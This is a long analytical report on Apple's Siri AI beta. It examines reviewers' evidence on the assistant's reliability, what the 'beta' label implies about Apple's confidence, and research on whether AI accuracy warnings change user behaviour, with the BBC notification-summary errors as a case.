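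Apple ended all three betas with known end dates in a major September release, which accounts for much of the difference in their lengths. Portrait mode came out in October and left beta the next September, after 11 months. The first Siri also came out in October but stayed in beta until the second September, for a total of 23 months. A beta may last twice as long only because Apple missed one yearly release, so these lengths are a crude measure of how much work each feature needed.

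If Siri AI follows the same pattern, it will leave beta in September 2027 at the earliest, after 12 months. I'm not confident in that date, because Apple may have taken Apple Intelligence out of beta between major releases and could do the same again. But all three betas with known end dates lasted at least 11 months, so it isn't unusual that Siri AI is still in beta after less than three months.

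## How reliable is Siri AI?

Most reviewers have found Siri AI much better than the old Siri, and the released version usually finds the right email, flight or booking. Its best-documented faults are slow responses, refusals to do things it can normally do, and failures to install. False answers are harder to assess because they are easy to miss, and nobody seems to have counted them properly.

### Reports from inside Apple

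The earliest evidence comes from Mark Gurman's sources and concerns versions that Apple never released. In February 2026 MacRumors relayed his reports that the new Siri took too long to respond, didn't process some queries properly, had "continual issues with accuracy" and included features that didn't work reliably. These faults kept the new Siri out of iOS 26.4.

That spring, MacTrast's *No New Siri Features in Initial iOS 26.5 Beta* repeated the complaints about speed and misread queries. It also reported Gurman's view that development was further along than a year earlier, and contrasted this with the "barely functioning" version Apple had shown in 2024.

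Neither article gives a success rate, and "accuracy" could refer to misheard requests, wrong actions or false answers. Apple had about seven more months to work on the software after the February report. The reports help explain the delay, but they are weak evidence about what Apple released in September.

### The summer betas

Siri was already unreliable before the rebuild. Daring Fireball's *Siri Is Super Dumb and Getting Dumber* (2025) tested it with a question about high school sports champions in North Dakota. On a Mac without ChatGPT integration, Siri declined to answer and offered web links, the first of which was fairly useful. With Apple Intelligence and ChatGPT, Siri gave an answer that was "completely but plausibly wrong". In this test, adding a language model replaced a refusal with a misleading answer, which was reason to worry about a Siri built entirely around such models.

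Many testers of the iOS 27 betas were pleasantly surprised. Christoffel (2026) wrote *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for* in July, after more than a month of use. He described himself as a casual user who mostly uses AI in place of web search, and guessed that this made him typical of iPhone owners. Sparks (2026), in *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*, agreed with the technology reviewer Joanna Stern that the new Siri was very good, though he found it much less powerful than his own setup with Anthropic's Claude. *The New Siri AI* called it "reliably intelligent" despite "bugs and glitches and edge-case quirks".

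Two testers repeated demonstrations of what Siri was supposed to do. Cult of Mac tried Apple's examples on the first beta, along with similar questions about the writer's own life, and found that Siri AI did as well as in Apple's demonstration in nearly all the tests. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* reran requests the blog had first tried in 2018. Siri AI "flawlessly" handled one for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office", a phrase the old Siri had always mishandled.

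Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better* is the most encouraging report on invented answers. The reviewer hadn't caught Siri AI making something up "even once", and it said so when it couldn't find an answer.

Other testers had more mixed results. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* found Siri AI good at finding specific photos, such as passport headshots, and at using context from the phone. But it immediately failed on questions about phone settings, without explaining why or suggesting where to look. It found delivery messages only when the reviewer used Apple's Mail app instead of Gmail. Through the camera, it identified a Muji pen and its nib size but didn't recognise an Ikea cup. On Apple's developer forum, *Siri AI broken* reports repeatedly getting the reply "Uh oh, something went wrong" when asking for the date of the next Friday the 13th.

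Siri AI's performance also seemed to vary between test versions. PhoneArena's *Siri AI is faster in iOS 27 beta 2* found the second beta quicker than the first, though it couldn't look up past stock prices. PhoneArena's *Apple iOS 27 Beta 3* reported that the third beta gave less detailed answers and "many more" incorrect ones, responded more slowly in some cases, and tended to cut users off before they finished speaking.

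The beta 3 article includes neither the questions nor a count, either of which would have made it important evidence. PhoneArena published it on the day Apple released beta 3, so the comparison is based on a few hours of use at most. Many of Siri AI's answers also come from Apple's servers, which Apple can change at any time, so poor answers that day might have had little to do with the software on the phone.

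### Ten questions for Siri AI, Gemini and ChatGPT

The clearest comparison with rivals also dates from the summer. For Stuff's *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini*, editor-in-chief Dan Grabham put ten questions to a beta of Siri AI and to Gemini, and printed the answers in full. ChatGPT had suggested the questions, which Grabham then edited, to test reasoning, honesty and creativity. A follow-up, *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*, added ChatGPT to the comparison.

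Grabham gave no scores. Three of the questions have no single right answer: whether lying is ever acceptable, a medieval-style poem about Wi-Fi, and something the assistant doesn't know. The table shows the main answers to the other seven.

| Question | Siri AI | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer has 17 sheep and all but 9 die. How many are left? | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | 5 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
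| Who won the 2034 World Cup? | Not played yet | Not played yet | Not played yet |
| Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100? | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| When do two trains between London and Birmingham meet? | 11:13:20 | 11:13 | 11:12, then corrected to 11:13:20 |
| What does the subway from Times Square to Coney Island cost? | $2.90 | $3.00 | $2.90 |
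| I'm flying from London to Sydney tomorrow. What will the weather be like? | Forecast for Sydney, Australia, noting that there are other Sydneys | No forecast without knowing which Sydney | Forecasts for London and Sydney |

Siri AI got all five puzzles and trick questions right, but several are famous and probably appear many times, with their answers, in a language model's training data. The questions are too easy to distinguish between three good assistants.

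The subway fare shows how easily a plausible wrong number can be overlooked. Siri AI and ChatGPT both gave $2.90, but Gemini cited a notice from the MTA, which runs the subway, about a new flat fare of $3.00. The $2.90 figure was therefore probably out of date. Grabham had the answers side by side but didn't point out the difference. He praised Gemini for explaining how to pay, and in the second article he called Siri AI's responses "generally very accurate".

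The two articles also count as only one test of Siri AI. Both print the same answers from it, including the temperatures for "tomorrow" in Sydney, so Grabham seems to have reused them.

Siri AI has an advantage with personal questions because it can search the phone. In Android Authority's *Siri AI vs Gemini hands on comparison*, Gemini found nothing about an upcoming event in the reviewer's connected inbox despite several attempts, and Siri AI won that round. The two described what was on the screen about equally well.

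Siri AI is well behind the strongest systems on harder work. Federico Viticci wrote in MacStories that Apple's models "feel like models from two years ago". He spent his first weeks with Siri AI trying to use it in place of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and decided that this was the wrong approach. But *Siri AI Beta* (2026) quotes him calling Siri AI "dramatically better" for what people normally ask of Siri, such as setting several timers with one command.

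### Reviews of the released version

The technology writer David Pogue ran the largest test of the finished software, putting 125 requests to Siri AI in its first week. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, reported "some surprising successes and a few failures". Snell thought the failures showed where Apple should improve Siri, especially by connecting it to more apps, including Health, but he concluded that Siri AI is "not perfect, but it's quite good". Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, also reported that the tests had impressed Pogue. Neither article gives the number of requests that succeeded or failed.

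Pogue then published a log of his own requests, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026). The entries from Wednesday evening to Thursday evening contain 14 requests and two clear failures. Siri AI gave him his flight time, his hotel membership number and the date of his son's college family weekend. It identified from his photos the barbecue restaurant he had visited on an earlier trip to Austin. It also correctly named the three women in Greek mythology who shared one eye.

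Other reviewers had similar successes. *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026) describes asking about a half-remembered donation to a software developer, and Siri AI found the thank-you email within a second or two. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) reports that it found holiday dates in an email and details of an airport transfer in a group chat. Siri AI is probably best at searching the user's own messages.

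The failures are quite varied, and some have little to do with language models.

The best-documented example of Siri AI stating a false fact is still the subway fare from the summer. The most similar case in Pogue's log came when he asked for the closest food "of any kind". Siri AI sent him to a vending machine about 450 feet away, inside a locked federal building. The machine may well have been where the map showed it, but the answer was useless because he couldn't get in.

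Siri AI can get personal details wrong. *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who asked it to read out what was left on a shopping list and found only after getting home that it had left out some items. Repeating the request gave "the same half-right response". This failure is worse than it looks, because a list with missing items sounds just like a complete one. Pogue had a milder problem when he asked for a photo of himself with Tim Cook and Siri AI replied that it couldn't find any. He had never labelled Cook's face in his photo library.

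**Wrong actions.** When podfeet opened an old conversation in the Siri app, windows from unrelated apps sometimes popped up. Another user reproduced the fault, and it was gone in macOS 27.2. Persaud's iPhone often answered requests meant for the Apple Watch, sometimes from another room. The old Siri had done this too, and Persaud found Google's Gemini better at choosing the right device. These faults are annoying but much less serious than sending a message to the wrong person.

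Users report that Siri AI sometimes refuses requests or doesn't respond. On walks, podfeet often asks Siri to set a reminder or send a message through Telegram, and both usually work. But sometimes Siri AI says that the iPhone must be unlocked first, or "I'm sorry, but I can't send a Telegram". Podfeet could find no pattern in when it required unlocking. Persaud sometimes saw the Siri bubble appear, asked a question and got no response, often enough "to be a trend". Reddit users cited by Stinson complained that Siri AI wouldn't turn on lights, wouldn't read messages while the phone was locked, and didn't register commands in some accents.

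The occasional refusals may matter more to users than features that never work, because people can learn not to ask for something Siri AI doesn't do but can't predict when a request that works on most days will fail.

Users also complain that Siri AI is slow, mostly with simple commands. podfeet waited 5 to 10 seconds for it to pass on a command to open the garage door through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling home devices. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called the software "*really* capable" but waited several seconds for it to pause audio, and remembered the old Siri as at least a little faster. A delay of a few seconds is harder to forgive when pausing a podcast than when searching years of email. Gurman's sources had also complained of slow responses, although it isn't clear that the cause is the same.

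Apple has fixed some problems since the release. According to Stinson, iOS 27.2 improved how Siri AI remembers preferences and past conversations. But Stinson and Persaud both wrote after that update and still had long lists of complaints.

### When Siri AI doesn't install

Some owners couldn't test Siri AI's answers at all. *iPhone 16 Pro failing to install new Siri Beta*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, describes a phone whose owner first tried to turn on Siri AI in the second beta. The phone displayed "Adding support for Siri is in progress" and stayed that way through the eighth beta and the release candidate, the near-final version Apple then released to the public. Others in the thread had been stuck since the first beta.

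Users in the thread reported several different fixes, so the same on-screen message may well have had several causes. Two people got Siri AI working after moving to the iOS 27.2 beta, though one wasn't sure the update was the reason. Another removed parental-control restrictions and switched the App Store back on, and the download began after a restart. For one user, Siri AI sometimes worked while the phone was charging and stopped when it was unplugged. An Apple engineer asked for patience while the team worked on the problem.

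In another forum thread, *iOS 27 beta 3/4*, the owner of an iPhone 15 Pro reported on 15 September that Siri AI still wouldn't start on the released software, although Apple's support staff had said the September release would solve the problem. The phone was storing 6.78 GB of Apple Intelligence data, twice as much as during the beta, so the download had at least begun. Siri AI worked on an iPad Pro on the same account.

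During testing, that phone sometimes had no working Siri. With the region set to the United States, it responded to "Hey Siri" and then hung, and the old Siri didn't take over.

Apple had marked this owner's bug reports as having "more than 10 similar reports". The fault therefore affected more than one phone, but the label doesn't show what share of Siri AI's users had it. The threads don't show this either, because people whose phones work have little reason to post in them.

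### What Apple's own tests measure

In June, Apple also published test results for its smaller on-device model, which improved less than the main server model did over its 2025 version. Graders preferred the new on-device model on 45.6 percent of prompts and the old one on 23.3 percent.

Apple also had graders score answers one at a time. Overall satisfaction with the main server model was about 36 percent higher than with its predecessor, in relative terms. The most powerful model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, scored roughly 10 percent higher again. It is hard to tell how good these scores are without the starting level, since a 36 percent relative improvement could take a score from 50 to 68 out of 100, or from 70 to 95.

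Apple didn't publish a separate score for truthfulness or compare its models with those of other companies. The main tests also cover the models, not Siri AI as a whole, which has to understand speech, search the right app and carry out the request.

Apple published a few results for finished features. Graders preferred its new dictation to the old system by 44.7 percent to 17.6 percent, which fits Engadget's impression that dictation had become much more accurate. Apple gave no comparable figure for Siri AI's answers. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* noted at the time that Apple had published no benchmark results (scores on standard tests that outsiders could compare) for the new models. Apple promised a technical report later that summer with benchmarks and updated evaluations.

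### How much can a reviewer's impression show?

Suppose a reviewer asks Siri AI 50 factual questions, checks every answer and finds four wrong. The error rate in the test is 8 percent, but another 50 questions would probably give a different figure. The 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true error rates that fit the result, runs from about 3 percent to 19 percent. Someone who asks ten questions a day could therefore get anywhere from about two wrong answers a week to about two a day.

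Techlicious' reviewer never caught Siri AI inventing an answer, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many answers the reviewer checked. For example, finding no errors in 50 questions would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7 percent.

Pogue's two failures in 14 requests give a rate of 14 percent, with an interval, calculated the same way, of about 4 to 40 percent. His set of 125 requests is more useful. If "a few failures" meant five, the rate would be 4 percent and the interval about 2 to 9 percent. But many of his requests were for tasks such as finding a document, so even an exact count of failures would mix missing features with false statements.

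Comparing two versions takes many more questions. If beta 2 got 4 percent of answers wrong and beta 3 got 8 percent wrong, a tester would need to ask each about 550 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. PhoneArena may have been right about beta 3, but a few hours of casual use couldn't establish that unless the change was very large.

These intervals account only for chance. They are reliable only if the questions are a fair sample of what people ask and the tester notices every mistake. Pogue deliberately chose a hectic day to show what Siri AI could do, and the Reddit users were posting because something had gone wrong. Missed errors are the bigger problem for measuring hallucinations, because a reviewer notices a refusal at once but has to check a false answer against another source. Reviews will therefore tend to make refusals look more common, relative to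 false answers, than they are.

### Is there a hallucination rate?

Neither Apple nor anyone else appears to have published a sound hallucination rate for Siri AI. Judging by the reviews, the released version is unlikely to be wrong most of the time on everyday requests, since several experienced users rely on it and would have noticed. But the reviews aren't enough to tell whether it is wrong 2 percent or 10 percent of the time.

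Researchers have tested other assistants more systematically. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the news in May, before Apple had announced Siri AI. An earlier NewsGuard audit, *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), tested the voice assistants ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+, but not Siri.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* describes how researchers tested voice bots with 20 false claims about health, politics and world news. They presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request for a radio script that repeated the falsehood. ChatGPT repeated the claims 22 percent of the time and Gemini 23 percent. Blachez and colleagues reported that Alexa+ repeated none of them.

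Those percentages are for other assistants, and the audit measured only how often an assistant repeats a falsehood that someone has given it. When someone asks Siri AI for a train fare or a booking number, the risk is that it will give a wrong answer that nobody suggested.

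## Does the label show that Apple lacks confidence in Siri AI?

The beta label is weak evidence that Apple has doubts about Siri AI. Apple has used the label for features that turned out well, and in 2025 it delayed a version of the new Siri that it didn't think was good enough instead of releasing it as a beta. Apple hasn't explained the label, so any account of its motives is an inference from its other statements and actions.

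### The case that it does

PhoneArena argued most forcefully that it does, in May, before Apple had announced Siri AI. It wrote that the label "speaks volumes" about Apple's confidence and gave the company "a graceful out". If Siri hallucinated wildly, disappointed people or compared badly with Google's assistant, Apple could say it had warned users. PhoneArena called the opt-out toggle "a customer service script written in advance", presumably because support staff could tell unhappy customers to switch back.

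AppleInsider thought the label "won't inspire confidence" among customers, especially after Apple had worked on Siri for so long. The same reasoning applies to Apple's own confidence, because a company that won't call a product finished after two extra years presumably knows of something wrong with it.

In a post that TechRadar's *Here we go again* (2026) reproduced, Mark Gurman took the label to mean only that Apple wouldn't market the assistant as "fully finished". A product can be unfinished because it lacks languages and features, but PhoneArena's argument depends on Siri being unfinished because it makes too many mistakes.

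PhoneArena also called the label an "admission", since in its view Siri had been half-finished software for most of 15 years. That history undercuts the argument, because Apple left the label off Siri for 13 of those years. If PhoneArena is right about the quality, Apple was willing to offer a poor assistant without calling it a beta.

Apple had to maintain the old Siri even without the toggle, for iPhones that can't run Siri AI and for languages that Siri AI doesn't support. Letting other people switch back to it probably took little extra work, so the toggle isn't clearly stronger evidence of a lack of confidence than the word "beta" is.

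At least one writer excused Siri AI's flaws on the grounds that it was in beta. In June, RedShark News' *Siri AI reaction* listed slow results, misunderstood requests and lost conversations, then reminded readers that "this is still beta software" with plenty of time to improve before release. All of iOS 27 was in beta then. By September, the reviewer David Pogue was testing Siri AI as a finished product and calling it "the final version", in a passage that Tsai quotes.

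Some reviewers thought Siri AI mostly worked. Tsai also quotes Federico Viticci, who found Apple's models "subpar compared to the competition" but wrote that "by and large, what Apple has built works". Andrew Cunningham thought Apple had "shipped something usable". Apple's staff had been using the software for months and probably expected reviews like these. They may still have worried privately about false answers, since Apple grades its models on truthfulness and hasn't published the scores.

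### What Apple's executives said

Apple's executives talked about Siri AI at length in June, but reports of their remarks contain no reason for the label.

At the keynote, Craig Federighi criticised companies that were "racing forward" with AI "without clear regard to the people" it should serve, according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward' Without Regard* (2026). A beta label would suit a company that presents its slower pace as a principle, but Federighi didn't make that connection in the quoted remarks. In the interview covered by MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026), he and marketing chief Greg Joswiak discussed privacy and why Siri won't act as a romantic partner. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026) describes a press session that was mainly about whether Siri had become a chatbot.

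Federighi sounded doubtful about AI agents, software that carries out long tasks with little supervision. He told reporters it was "very early days" for such tasks, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026), and RedShark News reports that he called agent functions "experimental". But Siri AI mostly doesn't do this kind of work, and Viticci complained that it had no "agent mode". Apple therefore left out technology it thought was immature instead of releasing it with a warning.

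Apple had made a similar choice a year earlier. In June 2025, Federighi said that the new Siri features worked internally but not well enough to ship (AppleInsider, 2025). In 2026, Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri engineering, said that Apple had built a first version on top of the old Siri and "had it working", but didn't feel it was "delivering on the vision" (9to5Mac, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Apple then rebuilt Siri from the ground up.

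All of Apple Intelligence had a beta label in mid-2025, so Apple could easily have released a Siri it had doubts about under the same label. Instead, it delayed Siri and accepted more than a year of bad publicity. Rockwell and Federighi had an obvious interest in presenting the delay as a matter of high standards, but the decision itself suggests that Apple doesn't use "beta" mainly as cover for software it doesn't trust.

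But Apple was under more pressure to release something by 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Gene Munster called that year's WWDC the most important in the event's history and warned that a disappointing Siri would further strain investors' patience. Apple may therefore have accepted faults that it wouldn't have accepted in 2025.

### Servers, languages and learning from users

There are several possible reasons for the label that don't involve doubt about quality, and each can be checked against what Apple did.

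Limited server capacity is one possible explanation for the label. Axios' *Apple debuts software updates amid Siri overhaul* reported that Apple attributed its daily limits to heavy server use. If capacity also explained the label, other features that use the servers heavily would probably have it too. Advanced image generation has usage limits but no beta label. Apple also kept the label on Siri AI when it ended the waitlist.

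A weaker version of this explanation is harder to rule out. Apple plans to charge for extra use and may want to see how much people use Siri AI before it settles the terms. If so, the label should disappear around when paid access begins, which hadn't happened by early November.

Limited language support may also be part of the reason for the label, but it doesn't seem to be the whole reason. Apple gave it as part of its explanation for the first Siri's beta label in 2011, and in June 2026 it mentioned the beta and its plan to add languages in the same sentence. But Apple could have labelled only the new languages as beta, and EconoTimes reported in October that English was still in beta along with the five additions.

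Perhaps Apple is keeping the beta label until the list of languages is complete. In the October announcement that Tsai quotes, Apple promised traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. Siri AI would then support ten of the 16 languages Apple Intelligence supports. The other six are Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Swedish and simplified Chinese, whose speakers live mostly in the European Union or mainland China. iPhone owners in those places can't get Siri AI, so Apple seems to be adding languages first where people can use them.

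Apple seems unlikely to be waiting for all 16 before it ends the beta, because it stopped calling Apple Intelligence a beta while it was still unavailable in China and some of its features didn't work in every language. If Apple is waiting for all 16, the end of the beta may depend more on regulators than on how well Siri AI works.

Many companies release betas to learn from real users, who ask things that testers wouldn't think of. Apple's promise to improve its models "during the beta period" fits this explanation, as do the changes to Siri's memory in iOS 27.2. But Federighi told his interviewers that "Apple doesn't get to know any of this stuff", referring to the personal data that Siri uses. Apple's servers don't keep the personal data in a request, so Apple can't read through failed conversations as easily as a company that stores them.

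Apple can still learn from bug reports and reviews, and it can measure the load on its servers. These sources are good for finding crashes, delays and refusals, but much less useful for finding false answers, because users often miss them.

### Caution after 2024

Apple had good reason to be careful after announcing Siri features in 2024 that it couldn't deliver. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 the delays were so obvious that Apple had stopped promoting the new Siri.

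iDrop News' *When Will iOS 27's New Siri AI Features Arrive?* (2026) contrasts the two launches. In 2024 reporters never saw even a staged demonstration of the new Siri. In 2026 nearly everything in the keynote was already running in the first developer beta, although testers had to wait for access to Siri AI. iDrop News didn't expect Apple to let itself "fail so publicly again". It thought the beta tag would stay until Apple was ready to "take the training wheels off".

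If Apple had become more cautious, we would expect it to promise less and show more working software. It did show more when Rockwell demonstrated Siri AI to reporters. He asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck, and Siri AI collected the answers from separate text messages. Apple was also careful about dates, saying in June only that the beta would come "later this year." It was much less careful in describing the product, which it called "profoundly more capable" in the title of its press release.

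Caution explains the label better than servers or languages do, but it doesn't rule out that Apple doubted Siri AI. Apple could have believed that Siri AI was good and still not wanted to risk its reputation on it again. It could also have known about particular faults. It would probably have used the label in either case, so the label is weak evidence for either one.

### How much can one word show?

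How much the label reveals about Apple's confidence depends on Apple's labeling habits, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Apple has 200 new AI features, of which it doubts 100 and thinks 100 are sound. Before looking at the labels, the chance that Apple doubts any given feature is 50 percent. Suppose also that Apple labels 95 of the 100 features it doubts "beta".

If Apple also labels 70 of the sound features, 95 of the 165 labelled features are doubtful, so the label raises the chance that a feature is doubtful only from 50 to about 58 percent. If Apple labels just 20 of the sound features, 95 of the 115 labelled features are doubtful, and the chance rises to about 83 percent.

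| Sound features labelled "beta" | All features labelled | Doubtful features among them | Chance that a labelled feature is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 165 | 95 | About 58% |
| 20 of 100 | 115 | 95 | About 83% |

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thinks Apple is less likely to have serious doubts about the 2026 version because it held back the 2025 one might start at 30 percent instead of 50. The same labelling rates then give about 37 and 67 percent. The 95 percent labelling rate for features Apple doubts may also be too high, given how long Apple left the label off the old Siri. A lower rate would make the label weaker evidence of doubt.

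How often Apple labels reliable features "beta" isn't known, but its record since 2024 suggests that it uses the label fairly freely. Its betas in that time include encrypted RCS messaging, Live Translation and Apple Intelligence.

Apple left the "beta" label off the other AI tools it announced alongside Siri AI, so the label isn't just habit. This is the best evidence that Apple saw Siri AI as a special case. But Siri AI is also much larger than any of those tools, and Apple had already failed to deliver part of it once.

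If Apple were confident in a big, closely watched AI launch, the chance that it would still use the beta label is probably closer to 70 percent than to 20. The two clearest examples, Apple Intelligence and Siri AI, both had the label, but two examples are very few, and nobody outside Apple can check whether the company thought either product was sound. On this estimate, the label should leave someone who was undecided about Apple's confidence still close to undecided.

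### The contrast with Google

PhoneArena called the contrast between Apple and Google the "real story." Google had just unveiled Gemini Intelligence with Android 17, including agent features that book rides and fill shopping carts. PhoneArena said Google was shipping it without a beta label or an "escape toggle."

This comparison is weaker than it sounds because PhoneArena was writing in May, when Google had only just announced its product and Apple hadn't yet announced its own. The article didn't quote the terms Google used for the new features, so it doesn't establish what label, if any, users saw when they got them.

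Companies also use other labels for unfinished products. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, as a "research preview" in January 2025. Amazon introduced its Alexa+ assistant that year through an "Early Access" programme, and Google labelled the first public version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model "experimental". Apple's rivals often give similar warnings in different words, so counting only the word "beta" would make Apple look more hesitant than them.

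If Gemini Intelligence had no label of any kind, that could mean Google trusted its product more than Apple trusted Siri AI, or just that Google was less inclined to warn people. The features are a better guide to how much risk each company would accept. Google announced agents that could shop and book rides for users, while Apple left most work of that kind out of Siri AI.

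## Does the label lead people to check what Siri tells them?

The label probably does little to make people check Siri AI's answers. The evidence is indirect, because researchers have tested plainer warnings than the word "beta". The label may give Apple the excuse that PhoneArena predicted, but it helps users only if they treat Siri's answers differently, for example by checking a flight time against the original email before leaving for the airport.

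### What Apple tells users about mistakes

OpenAI puts a typical accuracy warning in ChatGPT: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Apple's main documents about Siri AI mention the beta several times, but their main text contains no similar warning.

The "Try Siri AI (Beta)" section of Apple's *iPhone User Guide* covers supported phones and languages, the feature's absence from the EU, and possible usage limits. It ends with a note marked "Important", which links to Apple's website for more about features, devices and languages. Apple doesn't suggest checking Siri's answers anywhere in the section. In its privacy notice for Apple Intelligence, dated the day iOS 27 came out, Apple explains that Siri may search the web for a question about current events and describes what happens to the user's data, but doesn't discuss whether the answer will be right.

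Apple's marketing encourages people to rely on Siri AI. Apple invites them to ask about almost anything, "from important facts to recipes and travel recommendations", and promises "detailed, up-to-date insights".

The set-up steps that Vegvari described in November cover voice, enrolment and privacy, but not accuracy. A reviewer could easily leave out a line of small print, though, so Apple may still show an accuracy warning on one of those screens or under an answer in the Siri app.

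Apple prepared a different notice for use inside conversations. MacRumors' *Siri AI Might Tell You to Take Breaks* (2026) describes text in the first iOS 27 developer beta that would tell people how many hours they had been talking, suggest a break, and remind them that "Siri is not a person". This notice is about long use, so someone could follow it and still believe a false answer.

Siri AI sometimes gives people a way to check its answers. In June, iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up* tested it with questions about biblical references, accounting principles and cameos in 1990s sitcoms. The answers were accurate and came with links to their sources. These links make checking much quicker, though they don't warn people that an answer may be wrong.

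### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple has already released a beta feature that gave people false information. That feature, notification summaries, was among the first in Apple Intelligence. When several alerts from one app pile up, the iPhone puts a short AI-written summary at the top of the stack, and the user can tap it to see the originals.

In December 2024, in the week that Apple Intelligence reached the UK, one such summary of BBC News alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had not shot himself. Police had arrested him over the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive. The BBC complained to Apple that the summary made it look as though BBC News had published the claim. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* gives the full text, which also included accurate items about Syria and a police raid in South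 Korea. Those items probably made the false one more believable.

The BBC was mainly concerned about its reputation. It said audiences had to be able to trust anything "published in our name", including notifications, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*. Apple declined to comment at first.

Willison's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* described another error, in which the feature summarised a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Netanyahu as "Netanyahu arrested". Willison thought it irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines with no human review. The week after the BBC complained, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple pressured to drop AI news summaries*.

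More false summaries followed in early January 2025. City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of ‘misleading’ headlines* lists one that said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, and another that named Luke Littler world darts champion hours before the final began.

Apple then replied to the BBC that Apple Intelligence features were in beta and that it was using feedback from users to improve them. It also promised an update within weeks that would make it clearer when AI had reworded a notification (The Verge, *Apple says it will ‘clarify’ AI summaries after botching BBC headlines*). Reporters Without Borders objected that this only passed responsibility to users, who would have to work out for themselves whether a headline was true.

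The objection was strong because Apple used the word "beta" in Settings and in its marketing, while people read the summaries on the lock screen, next to the BBC's icon. For the label to help, someone who saw the Mangione summary would have had to remember that Apple Intelligence was a beta, realise that Apple rather than the BBC had written the line, and tap to see the original.

On 16 January 2025, Apple turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, and it released the finished update later that month. Apple kept summaries for other apps but put them in italics, let people switch them off for individual apps from the lock screen, and added a notice in Settings that summaries might contain errors. Apple brought news summaries back with iOS 26 that September and let users choose which kinds of app to include. Beside the news option, it warned that summarising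 might change a headline's meaning and told people to verify the information.

Apple therefore had both a beta label and an accuracy warning on the same feature. The accuracy warning was much more useful than the beta label because it described the kind of mistake to expect and appeared when people were choosing whether to get news summaries.

Nobody seems to know how many people believed the false headlines or tapped to check them. The known errors are those that journalists and readers happened to notice and publicise. Siri AI's errors will often be harder for outsiders to notice. The BBC has good reason to complain when a false headline appears under its name, but if Siri AI gives someone the wrong hotel confirmation number, only that person is likely to find out.

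### Do general warnings change what people do?

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested OpenAI's warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw advice, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and they could change their answer. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's two-sentence warning in a prominent notice.

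Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for those who didn't. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI more often (60 percent versus 51 percent), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The result is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title suggests. Students in both groups rejected the advice about 85 percent of the time, so the notice had little room to make them more careful, as Kıyak and colleagues point out. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the notice halved the odds of switching or that it doubled them.

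The students also differed from most Siri users. They had training in the subject and had already committed to an answer, while someone who asks Siri AI for a train fare usually has no answer of their own.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer warnings in a larger experiment, with 500 American adults randomly assigned to five groups. One group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 people first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models, with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. They couldn't skip ahead for five seconds, and they had to rate how important each card was. Some groups got cards specifically about health, and some also got cards on how language models work.

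Everyone then read the same five AI conversations, on diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. People who had seen the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for the group with the short notice. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

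The cards didn't make people more confident about when to use AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85 on a five-point scale, against 3.97 in the group with the short notice, a difference small enough to be chance. Confidence is an imperfect measure because someone can be confident and wrong. In the group without cards, people who understood language models less tended to report more trust in them and more confidence in judging when to rely on them.

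The experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself, because everyone saw at least that short notice. It does show that a detailed warning lowers trust more than a short one. But Zhou and colleagues asked participants to read and reflect for several minutes, and most people turning on a new phone feature would probably tap through as fast as they could.

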